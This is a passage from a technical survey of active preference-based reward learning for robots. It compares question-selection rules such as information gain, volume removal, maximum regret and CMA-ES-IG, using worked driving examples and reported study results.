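Suppose a passenger likes a larger gap (weight 0.5) but strongly dislikes hard braking (weight −0.8). The designer has included speed and gap as reward features, but not braking. The robot shows two trajectories at the same speed, one of which leaves a gap 2 units larger but brakes 2 units harder. The passenger's reward for that trajectory is 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 relative to the other, so they pick the one with the smaller gap 65 percent of the time.

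Because the robot registers only the difference in gaps, it infers that the passenger dislikes larger gaps. After many such questions its estimate settles near −0.3, and further answers make it more certain of the wrong sign. In steady traffic, where no one has to brake, it would follow other cars too closely. If braking varied independently of the gap, the missing feature would mostly make the answers look erratic, as if β were lower.

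Choosing better questions doesn't help if the reward features leave out braking. The most revealing question would compare two trajectories with the same speed and gap but different braking. Their feature difference ψ is zero, so the robot treats them as identical and the answer can't change the posterior, whether volume removal or information gain picked the question.

A feature can also have the wrong shape. The speed feature in the 2019 Driver task is the average squared difference between the car's speed and a fixed target. Its weight can represent how much a passenger minds departures from that target, but not a preference for a different target.

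### Gaussian-process rewards

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, drop the weighted sum. They assume that the reward is some function f of the trajectory features and represent the robot's uncertainty about f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any answers, the rewards of two trajectories are correlated according to how similar their features are:

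k(φ, φ′) = exp(−θ ‖φ − φ′‖²)

The constant θ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the researchers set the reward at one arbitrary point to zero, which slightly changes this formula. An answer about one pair of trajectories also changes the estimated rewards of similar trajectories.

They replace the softmax with the similar probit rule, in which the person picks ξ₁ with probability F((R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)) / (√2 σ)), where F is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the noise. After each answer, the robot approximates the posterior with a new Gaussian process, which gives the expected reward difference Δ and its variance g for any pair. The robot computes information gain from Δ and g without drawing samples. Its uncertainty about the answer is the entropy of a choice with probability F(Δ / √(2σ² + g)), and a similar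 formula approximates the human's uncertainty. When Δ = 0, the gain is about 0.17 bits if g equals σ² and 0.58 bits if g is ten times larger. A pair of identical trajectories has zero gain.

The printed formula for the human's uncertainty seems to use half the noise variance of the response model. If used as printed, it would assign up to a quarter of a bit of information gain to a question about two trajectories whose rewards the robot already knows exactly.

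Bıyık and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with a linear reward model on Driver and Tosser, choosing questions by information gain for both. When the simulated users' true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted their answers better. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Choosing questions by information gain also worked better than choosing them at random. That result depended on a test set of deliberately varied trajectories, because most randomly generated ones were uninteresting.

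The journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), added Swimmer, a simulated robot with ten features. When Swimmer's true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 questions. Choosing a question from a set of 1,000 trajectories took about 83 seconds on each task, longer than the 45-second waits that people complained about in the Fetch study.

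### Teaching a robot mini-golf

The 2020 paper also tested the method with ten people and a real Fetch arm. Each person gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9 and taught the robot which to hit. The robot didn't know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Participants answered 15 questions for each of three methods, in mixed order, plus five random test questions.

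| Reward model and questions | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures (p < 0.05). The prediction test had only 50 answers, five from each of ten people, so the gap between 74 and 62 percent is six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence. The linear model with well-chosen questions got a lower average rating than the Gaussian process with random questions, so in this task the form of the reward mattered more than the selection rule. The researchers built the task to expose the weakness of linear rewards, so the gap between the two models would probably be smaller on tasks with well-designed features.

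A Gaussian process can model the reward as any smooth function of its features, but it can't account for features that were left out. It could learn the passenger's ideal speed, but not their dislike of braking if braking isn't a feature. It also needs a lot of computation when there are many features or answers.

### Learning a feature from the answers

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) keeps the weighted sum of features but learns one of them. It adds a small neural network to four hand-coded driving features. At each moment, the network takes the car's position across the road, its distance to the other car, its heading and its speed, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the network and the reward weights together so that the reward predicts the person's answers. The hand-coded features keep most of the reward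 interpretable.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 70 questions for training, 30 for choosing among trained networks, and then 75 for testing. The extra learned feature improved prediction by 2 to 21 percent for every driver except the one whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. Adding more learned features brought no significant further improvement.

Because the network's only inputs were these four numbers from one moment at a time, it couldn't recognize hard braking, which is a change in speed between moments. Katz and colleagues also chose the training questions using only the hand-coded features, so the robot never looked for questions that would expose a missing feature.

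Katz and colleagues decided against using information gain to choose questions. In one example, that method produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and a car that leaves the road and drives backward. The question is informative under the model, but the answer reveals little about how someone likes to drive. Katz and colleagues instead used a form of the disagreement method, so that each trajectory would be the best one for some plausible driver.

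### Information gain for neural networks

A neural network can represent the whole reward without hand-coded features. But to calculate information gain, the robot needs samples from its posterior over the network's parameters. Even for a small network with 5,000 parameters, the posterior's covariance matrix alone has 25 million entries.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces this problem with a method called PreferenceEKF. The method first trains the network on eight answers and records how its parameters change. From this record it extracts 200 directions in parameter space and lets the network vary only along those, so the covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking uncertain quantities, updates the mean and covariance by treating the response model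 as linear near the current estimate. The robot then samples 100 networks from the updated distribution and computes information gain with the 2019 formula. Because the filter needs only the latest answer, the robot never retrains on earlier ones.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories of simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a maze. A program answered 60 questions per task and got roughly 5 to 15 percent wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers significantly better than three of four existing ways of estimating a network's uncertainty (p < 0.001 for each). Its lead over the fourth, which samples only the last layer's parameters, was not significant (p = 0.064), but that method took 780 minutes to train, while PreferenceEKF took 12.

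PreferenceEKF made information gain practical to compute, but choosing questions this way gave it only a small advantage over random questions that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). An ensemble of five separately trained networks benefited much more from information gain (p < 0.001), though it still predicted answers less well than PreferenceEKF.

The study also indirectly tests volume removal. One of the alternative objectives picks the pair whose predicted answer has the highest entropy, which for pairwise questions is the pair that volume removal would pick. Zhou and Biyik rank information gain first, disagreement between the sampled networks second and entropy last. With entropy, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random questions.

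For V-D4RL, which provides camera images instead of numerical states, Zhou and Biyik used a pretrained image network and applied the filter only to the layers that turn its output into a reward. This setup needed 150 initial answers instead of eight. PreferenceEKF performed about as well as the ensemble on three tasks. Choosing questions by information gain seemed to help overall, but the effect varied by task.

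When the answers came from many real people, none of the methods predicted well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the people had different preferences, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. They designed their method for one person at a time, and whether it would work for much larger reward models is unclear.

The filter also needs a setting for how noisy the answers are, separate from β. If this setting is too low and the initial uncertainty is high, the network overfits to the first few answers. If the noise setting is too high and the initial uncertainty is low, the network barely learns. Zhou and Biyik tuned these settings by trial on tasks where they controlled the error rate of the simulated answers, but a designer can't control how often a real person makes errors.

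## Whether learning the reward weights is the right target

Very different reward weights can lead to the same movement, so an answer can teach the robot a lot about the weights without changing what it does. Neither volume removal nor information gain takes this into account. Wilde and colleagues therefore argued in 2020 that a robot should ask questions that distinguish between weights leading to different behavior.

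### Two passengers who want the same thing

Suppose a car catches up with a slow truck. It can pass in the empty left lane, push through the traffic in the right lane, or stay behind the truck. These trajectories score (3, 3), (2.5, 0) and (0, 2) on speed and gap. The passenger's reward weights w are (1, 0) with probability 0.4 (they care only about speed), (0, 1) with probability 0.4 (they care only about the gap), and (−1, 0) with probability 0.2 (they want to go slowly).

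The weights for speed and for room are perpendicular, so their alignment is 0. Both passengers still want the left lane because it is the fastest and leaves the most room. The table compares two questions the robot could ask. The last column assumes the car then takes the trajectory with the highest expected reward. If the robot asked nothing, that reward would be 1.80.

| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward after the answer |
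|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane or stay behind? | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.91 |
| Left lane or stay behind? | 0.43 | 0.40 | 2.21 |

Volume removal and information gain both pick the question about the right lane. Its answer mostly shows whether the passenger prefers speed or room, which hardly matters while the left lane is free. The question about the left lane mostly separates passengers who want to go slowly from everyone else, and asking it leads to better driving.

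The same thing happens when a robot plans over continuous movements. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot going around an obstacle. Over a range of weights, the best path stays close to the obstacle on one side, and the planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough.

### Asking about the costliest mistake

Wilde and colleagues first addressed this in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019). They divided the weights into regions within which the best path is the same, and chose questions to rule out as many regions as possible. In some cases, though, every available question rules out only a few regions, and learning is slow.

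Their 2020 method looks at how much a mistake would cost. Let ξ_w be the best trajectory under w. The regret of acting on w when the person's true weights are w′ is

R(w, w′) = w′·φ(ξ_w′) − w′·φ(ξ_w)

This is the reward the person loses. The robot looks for the two weight vectors that maximize

p(w) p(w′) [R(w, w′) + R(w′, w)]

and asks the person to compare ξ_w with ξ_w′. (The 2020 paper defines regret as a ratio. The difference used here comes from *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*.) The two regrets add up to (w − w′)·ψ, where ψ is the feature difference between the two best trajectories. If both weight vectors lead to the same trajectory, ψ is zero and so is the score, however far apart the weights are.

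In the truck example, the passenger who likes speed and the one who wants to go slowly have a combined regret of 6. Multiplying this by their probabilities gives a score of 0.4 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.48. The score is 0.32 for room and slowness and 0 for speed and room, so the robot asks about the left lane.

Unlike information gain, maximum regret has no term for how hard a question is to answer. Wilde and colleagues expected its questions to be easy anyway, because a large regret means a large difference in reward. On Driver, simulated people answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94 under maximum regret, compared with 0.84 under information gain. With extra features added to Driver, the figures were 0.96 and 0.92.

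They also compared the two rules by the share of the achievable reward that the learned behavior lost, tracked over the ten questions. On the original Driver task, maximum regret did better between the second and eighth questions, and information gain did slightly better at the end. With the extra features, information gain stopped improving after about six questions, with a median loss of about 5 percent, while maximum regret brought its loss close to zero by the eighth. On the mobile robot task with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Information gain reached a median loss of zero by the eighth, but its average loss was still about 15 percent.

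Both rules learned the 19 weights poorly, so this task is the clearest case of a robot behaving well without knowing them. Both rules chose from the same small sets of 5 to 32 paths, so the pool of questions doesn't explain the result. The simulated people answered according to the softmax model, while the maximum-regret robot assumed a fixed 15 percent chance of error.

In 2021, Wilde and Bıyık, who had led the work on the two competing rules, jointly compared them in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. They used Driver with ten features and applied both rules to the same set of candidates, the best trajectories for 200 random weight vectors. The table gives averages over 284 simulated runs in which people could answer "About Equal".

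| Selection rule | Share of achievable reward after 5 questions | Share of achievable reward after 20 | Alignment after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Maximum regret | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Maximum regret was slightly ahead in behavior early on but lost that lead. Its estimate of the weights was much worse, and with low noise it predicted people's answers to new questions worse than random selection did. The paper explains that maximum regret concentrates on near-optimal trajectories, so the robot learns little about how a person would compare two mediocre ones. So the large advantage from 2020 on an extended Driver task didn't carry over to this one, although the added features were different.

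Neither paper tested maximum regret on real people. The 2021 paper tested information gain with 18 participants, who used a slider to teach a Fetch robot how to serve a drink. After ten questions, they rated the learned behavior 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 after random questions (p ≈ 0.05).

### Learning the reward up to an equivalence

Maximum regret needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights. Ellis, Ghosal, Russell, Dragan and Bıyık removed this requirement in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that says how similar two rewards are for the purpose at hand, and the robot asks the question that maximizes

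Σ_q E_{w,w′}[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / P(q | Q)

Here w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior, and P(q | Q) is the average probability of answer q. The expression equals the expected similarity of two weight vectors drawn from the posterior after the answer. As with information gain, the robot can compute it without sampling a new posterior for every possible answer.

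The simplest choice sets f to 1 if both weight vectors have the same best trajectory and to 0 otherwise. The score is then the probability that the two drawn vectors share a best trajectory. In the truck example, this probability is 0.68 before any question. The right-lane question would raise it to 0.72 and the left-lane question to 0.83. Once all the remaining weights have the same best trajectory, no further question can raise the score.

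Setting f(w, w′) to log p(w | D), where D includes the new answer, gives information gain. This f doesn't depend on w′, so averaging over w′ gives P(q | Q), which cancels the denominator. What remains is the expected log density of the new posterior, which is the negative of its expected entropy. Maximizing this also maximizes information gain, because the entropy before the answer is the same for every query. Information gain is a special case only in a formal sense, because this f doesn't measure how similar two rewards are.

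Information gain can waste questions on telling apart rewards that produce the same behavior, as Ellis and colleagues point out. They also argue that it can waste questions when many parameters produce the same reward, but this is wrong. If two parameter settings give every trajectory the same reward, they also predict the same answer to every question, so information gain gives no question credit for telling them apart.

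The experiments used three versions of f that don't require planning. The first measures how well each reward predicts the choices the other implies on a set of sample questions. The second, EPIC distance, ignores changes to a reward that never affect the best policy (the rule by which a robot picks its actions). The third compares how two rewards rank a set of sample trajectories.

In each experiment, the learner asked questions in one setting and needed the reward in another. In a synthetic test, ten of the 15 features had a different distribution in the new setting. In a simulated feeding task, the learner asked about the movements of one robot arm to learn where a different arm should hold a spoon. In the last test, it learned a reward for writing quality from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied it to one on philosophy. The new objective beat information gain in all three,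 by up to 85 percent.

All the answers were simulated, and about 95 percent of them agreed with the true reward. More importantly, the designer gave the new objective sample trajectories or questions from the new setting, which information gain had no way to use. The results show that it helps to know where the robot will work, but not which objective is better when nobody knows. The paper also gives a guarantee for greedy selection if f makes the objective adaptive submodular, but it doesn't show that any of the three versions does.

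Other work combines the two aims. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses information gain, but applies it to the difference in expected reward between two policies. It finds the two plausibly optimal policies for which this difference is most uncertain, then asks the question that gives the most information about it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns from an expert's demonstrated actions instead of comparisons, and uses separate scores for learning the reward and for producing a good policy. In small grid worlds, each score matched or beat earlier methods on the aim it was designed for.

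### Questions that look like progress

A robot can also learn the right reward weights and still seem to be making no progress. Dennler and colleagues attribute this to how information gain chooses questions once the robot has nearly found the true weights. It favors questions that are both balanced and easy to answer. A balanced question requires two trajectories that are about equally good under the current estimate, and an easy one requires trajectories with very different features. Neither requirement favors trajectories that the person likes.

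For example, suppose that the features of all possible trajectories fill a circle of radius 1, and that the robot has narrowed the reward weights w down to (0.2, 0.98) and (−0.2, 0.98). The best trajectory has a reward of 1. A question comparing (1, 0) with (−1, 0) has an information gain of 0.028 bits, and its two options have an average reward of 0. A question comparing (0.8, 0.6) with (−0.8, 0.6) has an information gain of 0.018 bits and an average reward of 0.59. Maximizing information gain selects the pair with the lower average reward because its trajectories are farther apart.

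Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy, CMA-ES-IG, in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*. It builds on an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, which draws candidate trajectories from a bell-shaped distribution over the features and has the person rank them. The search then moves the center of the distribution toward the favorites and widens it in the directions that seem promising. With CMA-ES alone, the candidates improve from round to round, but they are often so similar that people struggle to rank them.

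CMA-ES-IG draws more candidates from the same distribution and shows only a few that are far apart. The 2024 version defines these few as the set with the highest information gain and approximates that set with medoids, like those used for batches. The extended version, *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), groups the candidates into clusters and shows the cluster centers. The robot still updates a posterior over w from the rankings but does not use it to choose the next question. So CMA-ES-IG takes from information gain only the preference for clearly different options.

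In simulation, 100 users each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The table gives averages over the 30 rounds.

| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Reward of trajectories shown, information gain | Reward of trajectories shown, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
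| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Information gain learned the weights better with four or eight features and worse with 16 or 32. The worse results probably come from the search for questions, not the objective itself, since good sets of four trajectories are much harder to find in 32 dimensions. With 32 features, choosing a question by information gain took about 6.3 seconds, compared with about 5 milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG. The printed formula for information gain computes the robot's uncertainty from the single most probable w, whereas the 2019 rule averages over the posterior. If the code followed the printed formula, the baseline differed somewhat from the method of Bıyık and colleagues.

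The four simulated tasks were landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice, each with four features. Information gain had the best alignment in all four. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was never worse by more than 0.03, but their main results for the voice task give it 0.80 against 0.85 for information gain. Their appendix lists different figures for the same comparison, 0.93 and 0.94. CMA-ES-IG showed people better trajectories in every task.

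Fourteen people then taught two real robots with each of the three methods. A JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and Blossom, a small tabletop robot, made happy, sad or angry gestures. In each round, participants ranked three trajectories without knowing the name of the method that had chosen them. They rated from 0 to 8 how much the robot adapted to them and how easy it was to use, and ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

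| Method | Adapts to me (0–8) | Easy to use (0–8) | Preference rank (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People found CMA-ES-IG more adaptive than information gain (p = 0.009) and preferred it (p = 0.009), but did not find it significantly easier to use. This fits the earlier finding that information gain produces answerable questions, and the complaint of Habibian and colleagues that such questions can mislead people about what the robot knows. Participants ranked information gain last even though they could check its progress by pressing a button at any time to see the robot's current best guess.

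The participants were all university students, and because there were few of them, the researchers pooled the results for the arm and Blossom. They didn't ask participants to rate the final behavior each method had learned. The study is good evidence about how teaching the robot feels, but it doesn't show that CMA-ES-IG makes the robot behave better.

### When the road changes

The case for learning weights is that they stay useful when the task changes. Suppose roadworks close the left lane in the truck example. The passenger who likes speed now wants the right lane, and the one who likes room wants to stay behind the truck. The expected reward on the new road is 1.59 if the robot asked the right-lane question earlier, 1.14 if it asked the left-lane question, which was better for the old road, and 0.80 if it asked no question.

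A posterior over the reward weights w also lets a robot plan trajectories that nobody has compared, predict which of two imperfect options a person would choose, and recognize when it is still unsure. Maximum regret methods also use a posterior, but their questions are about the best trajectories in the scenes the designer supplied.

How well learned behavior carries over to new scenes is less clear than it seemed in 2020. That year, Wilde and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the loss in one Driver scene and the loss in others. Wilde and Alonso-Mora later ran a similar test with 1,000 combinations of simulated users and scenes per task. The average correlation between the relative reward in one scene and in others was 0.48 for Driver, 0.44 for a navigating robot and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. They also proved that near-optimal behavior in training guarantees nothing about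 the reward in a new scene.

Their results also weaken the case for learning the weights. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was between 0.41 and 0.45 on the three tasks. Perfectly learned weights would work everywhere, but with ten features, alignment under information gain was only 0.79 after 20 questions.

The mobile robot results give designers good reason to target behavior rather than reward weights when they know the tasks in advance, have many features and can ask only a few questions. Information gain has done better with few features and at predicting how people compare arbitrary trajectories. No study here taught one robot with information gain and another with maximum regret, then compared their behavior in scenes that neither rule had used for its questions.
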